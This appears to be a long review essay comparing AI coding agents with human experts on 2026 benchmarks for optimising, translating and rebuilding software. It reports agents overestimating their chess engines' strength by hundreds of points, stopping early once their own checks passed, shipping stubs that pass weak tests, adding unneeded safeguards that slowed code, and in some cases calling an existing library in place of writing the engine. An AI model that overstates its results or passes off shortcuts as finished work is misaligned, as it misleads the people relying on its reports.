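Even a failed run can beat the published code on some measures. No agent passed the SVG-EAR task, and GPT-6 Astra came closest. It kept the overall design, but its code measures the estimation errors instead of predicting how large they will be. Every few steps, it computes exact attention for a small sample and checks how much exact computation each part of the model needs. It also corrects a bias in the published estimate. Astra's code generated every clip faster than the published code, and its videos were, on average, closer to those from full attention. It failed because picture quality fell outside the limits on two clips.

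The authors' code would also fail if it had to beat Astra's by the same rule, because it is slower on every clip, so neither version is better overall. The 42% of tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 failed may include mixed results like this one as well as cases where the human code was clearly better.

Other tests that use published research as the bar give a higher success rate. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report that Google's research agent improved on the best published result for 86 of 107 AI research problems, or 80%. The pass rule may account for some of the difference from FrontierCS 2, but ScientistTwo is also a different agent, and its problems all come from AI research.

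### Private lookups with two checksums

Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 produced the most inventive solution that Mang and colleagues describe. Its task was about private information retrieval, a technique that lets a user read a database entry without the server learning which one. For example, a patient could look up a disease without revealing which disease.

Downloading the whole database would keep the user's choice of entry private, but it would be slow. In the QuarterPIR method, the user's program (the client) first builds a compact summary of the database, after which each lookup takes only a short request and reply. The agent had to rewrite how the server answers, and it could also change the messages and the client. To pass, it had to return the right entry every time and beat the published code on bytes sent per lookup, every timing and client memory.

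Much of each reply in the published version goes unused. The server divides the database into groups and sends the answer along with one parity value (a number computed from many entries) for each group. The client needs only one of these values, to correct a part of its summary that it refreshed after the previous lookup, but it can't ask for that value alone because the request would show the server where the previous lookup went.

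Muse Wonder 1.0 had the server send two checksums in place of the full list of these values. This works because the client has its own version of them, which can differ from the server's in only two groups, and the client can identify those groups.

A small example with ordinary numbers shows why two are enough. Suppose the server's values for four groups are 5, 8, 3 and 6. The client knows that its values for groups 1 and 3, 5 and 3, are correct. It needs the value for group 2, but its values for groups 2 and 4 may both be wrong.

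1. The server sends the sum of all four values, 5 + 8 + 3 + 6 = 22.
2. It also sends a weighted sum, in which it multiplies each value by its group number: (1 × 5) + (2 × 8) + (3 × 3) + (4 × 6) = 54.
3. The client subtracts the values it knows. Groups 2 and 4 must add up to 22 − 5 − 3 = 14. In the weighted sum, they must contribute 54 − 5 − 9 = 40.
4. If x is the value for group 2 and y is the value for group 4, then x + y = 14 and 2x + 4y = 40. The only solution is x = 8 and y = 6.

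The server sends the same two checksums whichever groups the client wants, so they reveal nothing about the previous lookup. Two are enough even with thousands of groups. RAID-6 disk arrays use the same construction, with different arithmetic, to rebuild the data on two failed disks.

The change made each lookup 27% smaller, according to Faisal. Most agents passed this task, but no other passing run saved nearly as much. The idea did not stand out in either the pass rate or the combined score. GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a far smaller saving, and Mang and colleagues noticed the checksums only when they read the patches. Muse Wonder 1.0 ranks sixth of the 12 agents on their index of overall strength, so an employer who used only the top-ranked agent would have missed the best solution to this problem.

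A passing design can also have drawbacks. In another task, the system was BBQ, a circuit that selects which waiting packet a network switch sends next. Claude Opus 5.5 passed with the fastest design. It moved the circuit's counters out of memory and into registers, which respond more quickly but take up more of the chip. Its circuit was the largest of the three that passed, and it can't handle as many priority levels as the published design. Gemini 4 Argon's circuit was faster than the published one and roughly the same size. The judge ranked Claude's version first because the score is based on speed and not size, but an engineer with little room on the chip would probably choose Argon's.

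### The first FrontierCS

Models trailed human experts badly on the previous version of the benchmark. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 107 problems adapted from contests and similar sources, and on 49 research problems. The experts' solutions to the contest problems averaged 95.41 points out of 100, and the best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, averaged 29.37. The paper's conference version, which has 240 problems, also found models far behind.

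Part of that gap came from how the researchers chose the problems. Reviewers accepted a contest problem only if the human solution was much stronger than the best model's. The models also had to answer in one attempt, without running their code. When Gemini 3.0 Pro could keep the best of five attempts, its average rose to 52.06.

A little advice could also improve results a lot. In one problem, the model had to write a program that packs irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. GPT-5 Thinking usually recorded the shapes as a list of moves, which made overlaps hard to detect, and about 30% of its attempts scored zero. When the researchers added a single instruction to keep a grid of the rectangle, only about 10% scored zero, and nearly 80% scored between 80 and 85.

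Agents in FrontierCS 2 can run experiments and correct this kind of mistake, so their better results reflect this setup as well as better models. Human experts may no longer be ahead even on the older type of problem, since an agent beat all but one of the Calico contestants on a problem from Frontier-CS.

### Published code as an opponent

Each agent ran each FrontierCS 2 task only once, so small differences between agents mean little. Gemini 4 Argon passed at most 23 tasks in the paper but 26 on the later leaderboard. Its provider had blocked two of the original runs, and these counted as failures, but this explains at most two of the extra passes. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks, ran every model three times on each task because results vary a lot between runs.

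A larger uncertainty is how hard the human code is to beat. Its authors had no reason to optimise for this judge's thresholds, and some probably tried harder than others. One reference is an entry from a championship for branch predictors, the parts of a processor that predict which instructions come next, so its authors were competing on performance. Beating code of this kind would be stronger evidence than beating a prototype.

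The paper's authors also can't respond to an agent's patch. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) tested sixteen language models on TIS-100, a puzzle game in which players have spent a decade writing ever shorter and faster programs. Without access to the players' leaderboard, the models found 133 combinations of speed and size that no player had matched. Within days, players had taken up the models' programs and improved on most of them. The paper's authors might likewise improve on an agent's patch if they saw it.

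The agents may benefit from recalling work they saw in training. The papers in FrontierCS 2 date from as early as 2008, so a model may have seen a paper, its code and later improvements to it. Recalling the original code would give an agent a good starting point, but that code wouldn't pass tasks that require a speedup. Recalling a later improvement might be enough to pass them. The two checksums could have been recalled, since RAID-6 is well known, but using it here still required noticing that a method for repairing disks would solve a privacy problem. Comparing each model's pass rate on papers published before and after its training would show how much recall matters.

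Deleting the component also makes the agent's task easier. A researcher who wants to improve a system has to find a part worth changing, and may spend weeks on one that isn't. In FrontierCS 2, the missing code shows the agent where to work, and the published paper is proof that a good solution exists there. An agent given the complete repository and asked only to make it faster would have to find the right component first.

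## Making code faster at four sizes, from one routine to a whole repository

A direct test of scope would keep the kind of work constant and change only how much code the agent may redesign. FrontierRefactor, which Wang and colleagues published in October 2026, comes closest to this. In each of its 60 tasks, an agent must make working code faster without changing its behavior. The code ranges from an 18-line routine to a 48,000-line repository.

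### The observable contract

Wang and colleagues define a task's size by its observable contract, the behaviour that callers can see. An agent must preserve the contract but may change everything behind it.

| Size | Tasks | Median lines (range) | What must stay the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 18 | 48 (18–96) | One short routine's inputs and outputs | Converting a decimal number to binary |
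| Module | 18 | 186 (64–420) | The inputs and outputs of a component's functions | Measuring how much two texts differ |
| Package | 15 | 1,420 (580–3,850) | The functions a library offers to other programs | Matching file names to patterns |
| Repository | 9 | 14,280 (3,400–48,000) | Commands, printed output and files | Turning Markdown text into web pages |

A kernel here is any short routine, not specifically one for a graphics processor.

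The agent keeps the original language in half of the tasks and rewrites the code in Rust or Go, usually from Python or JavaScript, in the other half. Rust and Go programs tend to run faster because a compiler turns them into machine instructions before they run, so a faithful translation alone often makes the code faster.

The researchers started with 184 candidate tasks. They dropped 78 because the code to be improved took less than half of the program's running time. If a component takes 40% of the time, even making it instantaneous would make the program only 1.67 times as fast. This filter means that, as in FrontierCS 2, the agent doesn't have to find out which code is worth improving. They dropped another 46 tasks because the results or timings varied too much between runs.

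### The three gates

A submission has to pass three gates, in this order:

1. **Permitted changes.** The code uses only the libraries that the task allows, and doesn't interfere with the timing or store answers between runs.
2. **Identical behaviour.** The code passes every held-out check of its results, error messages and exit codes. There is no partial credit.
3. **Speed.** The code beats the original on every held-out workload by more than the measurement noise.

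For the third gate, the software divides the old running time by the new one on each workload d and keeps the lowest ratio:

r = min over d of T_old(d) / T_new(d)

The submission passes if r is greater than a threshold θ. To set θ, the researchers timed each original program against itself 50 times. Both copies are the same, so any apparent speedup is noise. The median threshold is 1.07, and the software raises it if the machine is unusually noisy during grading.

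Suppose a program takes 12, 8 and 5 seconds on three workloads, and θ is 1.07. One agent's version takes 4, 5 and 4.8 seconds. The ratios are 3, 1.6 and 1.04, so r is 1.04 and the submission fails, even though the total time has dropped from 25 seconds to 13.8. Another agent's version takes 11, 7.3 and 4.6 seconds. It only reduces the total to 22.9 seconds, but it passes because its lowest ratio is 1.09.

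### Success did not fall steadily with size

Six agents attempted every task three times and succeeded in 30.5% of the 1,080 runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest success rate, 40.0%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 34.4% and GPT-6 Astra with 30.6%. The test did not include Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model on FrontierCS 2.

| Size | Same language | New language | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
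| Kernel | 8.0% | 43.2% | 25.6% |
| Module | 18.8% | 49.4% | 35.8% |
| Package | 16.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Repository | 32.4% | 74.1% | 46.3% |

The agents did best on whole repositories, and the mix of tasks doesn't explain this. Only three of the nine repository tasks call for a new language, compared with about half of the tasks at other sizes. Giving equal weight to tasks that do and don't call for a new language would raise the repository figure to 53.3%.

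But if success rates typically differ by 35 percentage points between tasks, an average over only nine tasks has a margin of error of about 23 points either way. The rise from kernels to repositories could therefore be luck, though a steep fall is hard to reconcile with these results.

The nine repositories are also much alike, since they all either process structured text, such as YAML, XML or Markdown files, or translate one programming language into another. Their input and output are both text, which makes their behaviour easier to define than that of a database or a web service. Of the programs that agents had to rewrite in a new language, all three repositories were originally in JavaScript, while seven of the eight packages were in Python. Size, original language and type of program therefore change together.

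A larger task also gives the agent more places to find the one improvement it needs, whereas a 48-line routine may have only one slow step. FrontierRefactor shows that agents can modestly speed up a large codebase, but not that they can redesign one.

When agents rewrote code in a new language, the clearest fall was from modules, where 65.0% of translations preserved the original behaviour, to packages, where only 32.6% did. A library for other programmers has many small conventions, such as which error a bad input produces, and a translation has to reproduce them all. For one package that handles network addresses, a submission passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks and ran faster than the original, but failed the task. At repository size, 74.1% of translations preserved the behaviour, probably because only the program's output matters there, so an agent can ignore the conventions of the functions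 inside. The difficulty of a translation may therefore depend more on the number of visible behaviours than on the number of lines.

Some models struggled with packages more than others. Across both forms of task, Claude Opus 5 preserved behaviour in 80.0% of its package runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 35.6%.

*FormulaCode* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' attempts to speed up scientific Python projects with changes made by human experts. The agents used older models, including GPT-5, and did somewhat better against the experts on local work. Most came closer to the experts when the researchers grouped the timings by function than when they grouped them by module, though Claude Sonnet 4 in one harness showed the opposite pattern. The groupings cover the same set of changes, so they show how widely an agent's improvements spread through a project, not how well agents do on bigger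 jobs.

### Why correct code was often no faster

In FrontierRefactor, 774 of the 1,080 submissions preserved the original behaviour, but 445 of those were not measurably faster, with 208 slower than the original and 237 within measurement noise. The problem was worst when agents kept the code in the same language, where they preserved behaviour in 86.5% of runs but succeeded in only 17.8%.

Some agents slowed the code down by adding safeguards. One added unneeded locks to a program that buffers data, which slowed it by about 5%. Claude Sonnet 5 profiled an XML parser and compared versions repeatedly, but then added so many safety checks that the parser ran at 0.9 times its original speed. The worst submission, for a C++ image parser, ran about 30 times slower than the code it replaced.

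Other agents measured the wrong thing. For example, GPT-6 Astra tested its changes to a YAML tool on a made-up file with 10,000 entries, and the time fell from 1.54 seconds to about 15 milliseconds. On the held-out workloads, which involved reading real files, the tool was only 1.146 times as fast as before, just under the threshold of 1.157.

Some of the 237 results within the noise are probably real gains. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote a new memory allocator for the XML parser after finding that the program spent much of its time on small memory requests. This made the parser 1.107 times as fast, below the task's threshold of 1.153. On a machine with less timing noise, the same change might have counted as an improvement.

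Agents have trouble finding the slow code in other tests too. OpenHands (2026), which makes an open-source coding agent, reports that agents in the SWE-fficiency benchmark chose the wrong file or function about 71% of the time. They also tended to stop once they had found any small speedup.

Careful measurement helped DeepSeek V4.1 Flash make a sorting program 1.362 times as fast. The agent used a profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time, to find the slow parts. The original code evened out neighbouring numbers by moving one unit at a time from the larger to the smaller until they differed by less than two. It turned 10 and 3 into 7 and 6 in three steps, and a pair 1,000 apart took 500. The agent instead calculated how many units each pair needed to exchange and moved them all at once. It confirmed the gain with repeated timings before submitting the program.

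Across all runs, agents that repeated their timings at least ten times succeeded 42.6% of the time, compared with 21.5% for the rest. This is only a correlation, and an agent may time its code more often because it has already found a promising change. On 25 of the tasks, Wang and colleagues let Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra use up to 14 times as much reasoning, but neither model improved consistently.

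### How much timing feedback helps

The researchers used the same 25 tasks to test whether GPT-6 Astra would do better if it was told how fast its code ran. It submitted a version, received one of three kinds of feedback, and tried again, for three rounds in all. The feedback was based on different workloads from those used to judge success.

| Response after each round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
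|---|---|---|---|
| A request to try again | 16% | 24% | 32% |
| The measured speedup | 16% | 32% | 40% |
| The measured speedup and the noise level | 16% | 28% | 28% |

A bare request to try again raised the number of successes from 4 of the 25 tasks to 8, and with timing information the total was 10. Wang and colleagues emphasise the full rise, from 16% to 40%, but only two of the six extra successes can be attributed to the timing information, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The agents with the most detailed feedback did slightly worse than those with none.

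Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence with *PerfAgent*, a harness that shows the agent where the program spends its time and how much time the agent's changes have saved. The harness interrupts the running program 100 times a second and records which function is active. The functions recorded most often take the most time. After each submission, the harness reruns the relevant tests, profiles the new code and prompts the agent to continue. It keeps the fastest correct version from up to five submissions.

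On GSO, a benchmark of 102 past improvements to Python projects, PerfAgent raised the share of tasks on which GPT-5.1 matched a human expert's speedup from 19.6% to 39.2%. On 100 tasks from SWE-fficiency, the share rose from 26% to 74%. The starting figures come from a different harness, which may account for part of the gain. But PerfAgent also beat the best of five ordinary attempts, picked with hindsight, so extra tries alone don't explain the improvement.

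An agent has to find the slow code, which may be hidden. In one GSO task, 80% of the running time went into C code underneath a Python function. Python's standard profiler doesn't show what happens inside C code, so an agent that relies on it may optimize only the Python. With PerfAgent's profile, GPT-5.1 wrote a new C routine and made the function 5.87 times as fast. Sehgal and colleagues also found that agents fell furthest behind the experts when the experts had moved work into lower-level code.

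### Success clusters by task

Repeating a run helps only if the agent sometimes succeeds at a task it failed before. Claude Opus 5's successes were concentrated in tasks it solved reliably, and the other models showed the same pattern to different degrees. The table compares each model's results with those expected from independent attempts with the same average success rate.

| Model | One attempt | All three attempts | All three, if independent | At least one of three | At least one, if independent |
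|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 40.0% | 31.7% | 6.4% | 50.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.4% | 16.7% | 4.1% | 51.7% | 71.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30.6% | 16.7% | 2.9% | 41.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.1% | 13.3% | 1.8% | 38.3% | 59.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 26.1% | 6.7% | 1.8% | 46.7% | 59.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same success rate on single attempts. Fable solves more tasks at least once, so it is the better choice for someone who can test several versions and keep the best. Sonnet succeeds three times in a row on twice as many tasks as Fable, which matters more when nobody checks the work. A run cost an average of $18.57 with Claude Opus 5 and $0.50 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so a user could buy about 37 DeepSeek attempts for the price of one from Opus, though the clustering limits what the extra attempts would achieve.

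Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the same effect on repairs. They ran open models ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt. From these runs, the researchers estimated that it would solve 76.2% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 49.1% in all five. If every task had the same 63.5% chance of being solved on each independent attempt, those figures would be 99% and 10%.

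The pattern also appears outside programming. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts and solved 46.9% of the tasks all 20 times, so most of its successes were on tasks it solved every time. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 86.8% of the tasks at least once but only 22.0% every time.

### How the experts scored 100%

Wang and colleagues report that human expert solutions passed all 60 FrontierRefactor tasks, with an average speedup of 1.84, compared with 40.0% for the best agent. The human lead looks overwhelming, although nobody asked engineers to attempt the tasks three times under the agents' conditions.

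The 100% comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. Tasks that keep the code in its original language were based on an improvement already in the project's history, and translation tasks had human-written Rust or Go versions that passed the checks and ran faster. These solutions show that every task is possible, but not how often an engineer would succeed, because a task that every engineer had failed would have had no solution to include. The paper also doesn't report how long people worked on the solutions or how many of their attempts failed.

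The rules also ban outside code, though an engineer in ordinary work can often bring in a fast library. Without the ban, Claude Opus 5's success rate rose from 34.4% to 67.9%. An agent can also pass without matching the expert, since it only has to beat the original code by more than the noise.

GSO is stricter, requiring a model to match the expert's speedup. Claude Opus 4.7 has the best single-attempt result listed by Stanford AIMS Lab, at 44%. That puts it a little short of the crossover point if the experts' published code is the standard.

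This standard has its own weaknesses. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran 740 human improvements from three benchmarks on four types of machine. The improvements that met their benchmark's own rules in every run were 39 of 102 in GSO, 411 of 498 in SWE-fficiency and 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf. Most of those in SWE-Perf were so small that noise could hide them. On the 450 tasks from GSO and SWE-fficiency that passed, at least one of ten public agent submissions matched or beat the expert on 384 (85%). On most of the other 66, the best agent reached over 80% of the expert's speedup. Comparing the best of ten agents with one person's patch favors the agents, but the result shows that they can match most of these human improvements.

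Timing tests also don't show whether a project's maintainers would want the new code. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) compares real proposals to speed up open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 54.4% of the agents' proposals and 73.3% of those written by people. The agents' proposals were longer, with a median of about 130 changed lines, compared with 81 for people. The two groups did not work on the same problems, so the difference in acceptance rates may partly reflect which jobs people gave to agents.

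## Building whole programs from a complete specification

The agents in FrontierRefactor started with working code and needed to find only one good improvement. An agent that rebuilds a whole program starts with an empty folder and has to reproduce everything the original does. It also chooses the language, the data structures and how to divide the code into files. The scope is about as wide as a single task allows, but the openness is close to zero, because an agent that is unsure of the right output can run the original to check.

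### MirrorCode

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI released with METR in June 2026, has agents rebuild 25 command-line programs, including Unix utilities, language interpreters and cryptographic tools. An agent can run the original program but not read its code. It also gets documentation and some of the tests, but no internet access.

Suppose the program sorts the lines of a file, and its documentation mentions an option that drops duplicates. The agent needs to know whether "Apple" and "apple" count as duplicates. If the documentation doesn't cover this, the agent can run the original on a two-line file and copy what it does. A large program has thousands of such details, including the wording of its error messages.

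The agent can check its work against the visible tests any number of times, but Epoch AI holds out 34% of the tests on average. Final scoring runs on a separate system without the original program, so an agent can't succeed by submitting code that forwards every command to the original. The agent solves a task only if its program's output matches the original's exactly on every test.

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Even the failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI puts the leading models from a year earlier at about 30%.

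The best-known result is for gotree, an evolutionary-tree toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed one on a rarely used command for date annotations. They did not solve the task under MirrorCode's rule, though Epoch AI reasonably calls them near-perfect.

The MirrorCode paper, as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, reports at least one perfect run for 17 of the 25 programs and a best score of over 99% for four more. The agents struggled most with ruff, a Python code checker and formatter, and had particular trouble with an email authentication library and part of a mathematics package. Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the largest tasks, so the pkl version may have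 been near-perfect rather than perfect, like the versions of gotree.

Line counts can exaggerate the size of these jobs. One target, qsv_select, has 87,000 lines but only selects and reorders columns in a table. Most of that code presumably does things that the agent didn't have to reproduce.

All the programs are open source, so the models had probably seen some of the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on others that did, so recall can't be the main explanation for their success, though it may have helped.

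### How long would a person take?

Epoch AI and METR estimate that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree, but Epoch AI cites no engineer who has done the job. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI also estimates "weeks to months" for the hardest programs.

Even at the low end of the estimate, the agent was faster and cheaper than the engineer would be. At 40 hours a week, 2 to 17 weeks is 80 to 680 hours, or 6 to 49 times as long as the agent took. At $100 an hour, the engineer would cost $8,000 to $68,000. The engineer would have to finish within 14 working hours to be faster than the agent, and within two and a half hours to be cheaper.

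An estimate of how long the job takes doesn't show who would produce the better copy, because it assumes that the person finishes. Engineers might give up, hand in a version that fails 30 obscure tests, or get everything right in three weeks. A human baseline would record these outcomes. It would also show how much an engineer gains from knowing about evolutionary trees, which may partly explain why the top of the range is more than eight times the bottom. METR's time horizon has the same weakness for its longest tasks.

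A small baseline of three engineers working for two weeks each would cost $24,000 at the same rate, which is not very expensive by the standards of this research. A single agent run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

### ProgramBench and FrontierSWE

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) set a similar task for 200 programs but showed the agents no tests. The programs range from 212 lines to 2.7 million, with a median of 8,635, and include the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The median program has 770 held-out tests. In May 2026, none of the nine models evaluated passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs.

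The same model solved more than half of MirrorCode. The two benchmarks use different programs and also give agents different information. In MirrorCode, an agent can see from the visible tests that its program is unfinished, while in ProgramBench it has to judge this for itself. Opus 4.7 stopped after spending an average of $3.81 per ProgramBench task, compared with $251 for gotree. Agents submitted their programs voluntarily in 98% of all runs, so the six-hour limit was not the reason.

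Newer models do better. Vals AI's *ProgramBench* (2026), a leaderboard last updated on 19 November, uses the same tasks and time limit.

| Model | Average share of tests passed | Programs with at least 95% passed | Programs with all passed | Cost per program | Time per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 87.8% | 127 | 38 | $46.82 | 2 h 5 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.0% | 130 | 37 | $42.66 | 2 h 24 min |
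| GPT-6 Astra | 85.4% | 100 | 11 | $11.57 | 27 min |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85.3% | 92 | 6 | $2.87 | 1 h 10 min |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.7% | 82 | 5 | $17.66 | 1 h 11 min |

Claude Fable 5.2 passed every test for 19% of the programs, and GPT-6 Astra did so for 5.5%, though their average pass rates differ by only 2.4 percentage points. Requiring a program to pass every test magnifies small differences in pass rate. If failures were independent, a model would need to pass each test 99.91% of the time to have an even chance of passing all 770. The models that completed the most programs also cost more per completed program. Dividing the cost of all 200 programs by the number completed gives about $246 for Fable and $96 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which probably completed only the easiest programs.

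Fable rebuilt 38 of the programs in ProgramBench, so at least some of the tasks are possible, but nobody has shown this for all 200. A perfect score might be impossible because an agent can't know which details the held-out tests will check. However, the agent can run the original program on any input, so it can discover every answer if it thinks to try the right inputs. Yang and colleagues also audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented command or option.

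Neither MirrorCode nor ProgramBench publishes a human attempt. The original program passes every test only because the tests record what it does. An engineer would also have no realistic chance under ProgramBench's limits, since writing 8,635 lines in six hours means 24 lines a minute, without a pause to find out what the program does. The agents' low scores therefore don't show that human programmers are better.

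FrontierSWE, a benchmark that Chu and colleagues introduced on the Proximal blog in 2026, allows more time. Its second version, from September 2026, gives agents up to 20 hours for each of 34 tasks and runs every model five times per task, according to Epoch AI's summary page *FrontierSWE (v2)*. One task is to rewrite git, the standard tool for tracking code changes, in the language Zig. Others are to decode speech from brain recordings and to train a weather forecasting model. The headline score averages all the tasks, so only the separate score for implementation tasks is a useful measure of how well models build programs. The leaderboard data Epoch AI describes includes models' scores, costs and running times, but no human attempts.

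### Thirty-four chess engines

One way to vary a programming task is to change only the language. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) reports on 34 chess engines that two agents, Claude Code and Codex, built with models from early 2026 or earlier. The agents wrote 29 of the engines from scratch in 17 languages, ranging from Python and C to LaTeX, a typesetting language, and Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with eight commands. The count excludes Mojo, in which the agent's one attempt did not produce a finished engine.

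Chess rules are exact, so the same checks work for a chess engine written in any programming language. One check counts the legal move sequences of a given length from a given position. From the start of a game there are 20 sequences of one move, 400 of two and 8,902 of three, and an engine that mishandles a rule such as castling will eventually get a total wrong. Playing against other engines then gives it an Elo rating, which measures playing strength.

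In mainstream languages, building an engine typically took a handful of prompts from a researcher and an estimated $2 to $30 in model costs. In the harder languages, it took about 25 to 50 prompts and $60 to $480. More than 40% of those prompts dealt with debugging.

The engines in harder languages were also weaker. Only those in mainstream compiled languages reached ratings of 1,900 to 2,100, and the others were hundreds or thousands of points lower. A chess engine plays better when it can examine more positions per second, and some languages are slow, so lower ratings don't necessarily mean that the agents wrote worse code in those languages. Acher and Jézéquel list several other factors that they could not separate, including how well each model knew the language and how much they spent on each engine.

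No person built rival engines under the same conditions. For several of the languages, Acher and Jézéquel could find no earlier open-source engine of comparable scope to serve as a human reference. In C++, Stockfish is far stronger than anything the agents wrote, but its developers have been improving it for many years.

The agents usually measured their engines' playing strength without being asked, but their estimates were 200 to 1,100 points too high, because they played too few games and gave the engines too little time per move. An engine 200 points weaker than its opponent can expect to score about 24%, and one 1,000 points weaker would score less than 1%. The agents used these estimates to decide whether a change had helped and when to stop, so they tended to stop too soon. In a few cases, an agent called an existing chess library instead of writing the engine itself.

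### What goes wrong in large programs

Agents also stop too soon when they rebuild other programs. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) found that a single agent finishes as soon as its own checks pass, even if many held-out tests still fail. On atlas, a database tool in ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped when its program passed 47% of the held-out tests. When the researchers told it to try all of the original's commands and options before writing any code, its program passed 75%.

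Weak tests can hide features that exist only as stubs, which are pieces of code that accept a command but don't do the work. A stub will pass a test that checks only whether the program exits without an error. When Yang and colleagues had an agent write the tests for ProgramBench, a dummy program passed 18.5% of them on average. They then added software that flagged weak tests for the agent to revise, and the dummy's pass rate fell to 3.7%. An agent that relies on its own unchecked tests could easily mistake a stub for a finished feature.

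Another concern is that agents divide their code into fewer files and functions than the original programs do. Among ProgramBench solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median had 1,173 lines in three files, while the originals had 3,068 lines in 15. In a comparison of four models, the agents' programs had 10% to 29% as many functions as the originals. Some of the missing code may belong to features that don't work, and some of the originals may be needlessly long. But a few large files are harder for a team to divide up and change, and the tests don't measure this.

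A working program can also break when someone extends it, which programmers call a regression. MirrorCode and ProgramBench can't measure how often this happens, since their tasks end once the program exists. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) covers this later stage with 69 tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps in which agents build on their own code. The first step can require an entire system, such as a PHP interpreter whose reference version has 37,000 lines. A poor design there can make every later step harder. Agents spent a median of 45 minutes on each later step.

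Larger programs are harder to rebuild in full. In the May tests, every model did better on small utilities than on systems such as FFmpeg. FrontierRefactor did not show this pattern, probably because one good change was enough there. When an agent rebuilds a program, every extra command adds more behaviour to reproduce.

### Do parallel agents help?

Software companies divide large programs among teams, and a coding agent can similarly divide its work among subagents. These are separate agents that work on the same files, each with its own instructions and conversation. In a well-known demonstration that Lyu and colleagues cite, 16 Claude agents working in parallel wrote a 100,000-line C compiler that can build the Linux kernel.

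On ordinary tasks, subagents improve results only slightly. Lyu and colleagues drew 30 tasks at random from ProgramBench and 30 from NL2Repo, in which agents write Python libraries from a written description. Subagents raised the share of held-out tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. A single agent with the same budget did as well or better.

On ProgramBench, the gain from subagents came mostly from hard tasks. Subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's result on atlas from 47% to 77%, but telling the model to try out the original program first had achieved nearly as much at a fraction of the cost. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% without subagents, and adding them raised that by two points. Much of the benefit of subagents therefore seems to come from extra checking, which newer models do on their own.

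Subagents are more useful in very long runs. Lyu and colleagues picked three hard programs and kept the agents working until a budget of up to 20 hours ran out. These runs cost about $500 each with subagents, while a single agent that decides when to stop costs under $20. The team of agents eventually overtook the single agent at equal cost, except when the team's code broke.

Part of the reason is that a single agent with a very long conversation tends to keep making small edits that achieve little. Periodically replacing it with a fresh session, which sees the code but not the old conversation, led to faster early progress in every comparison. Teams also divided their code into more files. On delta, a program that displays the differences between files, the single agent put nearly everything in one file and finished clearly behind the team. Where the single agent also divided its code,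 the gap was small or the single agent won.

Three programs are too few to show how often a team is worth the money, but larger studies are expensive. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) puts the cost of a single pass through LoopsBench, another benchmark of long coding tasks, at up to $11,354.

### Human-written programs as the standard

These results show that wide scope alone doesn't remove an AI system's lead in speed and cost, at least for programs the size of gotree. They can't show whether AI or humans do better work, because an agent that has to match an existing program exactly can equal the human-written code but never beat it.

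An agent's program can beat the original on other measures, such as reliability. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to write new versions of ten Linux utilities, including the text-search tool grep. They tested the new and the human-written versions with fuzzing, which feeds a program random or mutated input to see whether it crashes or hangs. The AI-written versions were typically as reliable as the latest human-written ones, and often more so. They had fewer memory errors but were more likely to hang, for example in an endless loop.

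Fuzzing doesn't check whether a program's answers are right, and the researchers did not require the new versions to match the originals character for character. The agents also had a lot of human help. They worked from the utilities' manuals, following a process the researchers had designed, with separate stages for planning, coding and review. Even these long-established manuals left some behaviour undefined. When the agents found such a gap, they suggested an answer and a human operator made the decision.

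## Open-ended requests in large production codebases

A request such as "Can we safely cache this?" is high in openness, because it leaves out much of what decides whether the work is good. Caching means storing a result so that the system doesn't have to compute it again. "Safely" might mean that customers never see each other's data, that prices are never out of date, or both, and the right answer to the request may be no. An agent that rebuilds an existing program can settle any doubt by running the original, but an engineer who receives this request has nothing similar to check against.

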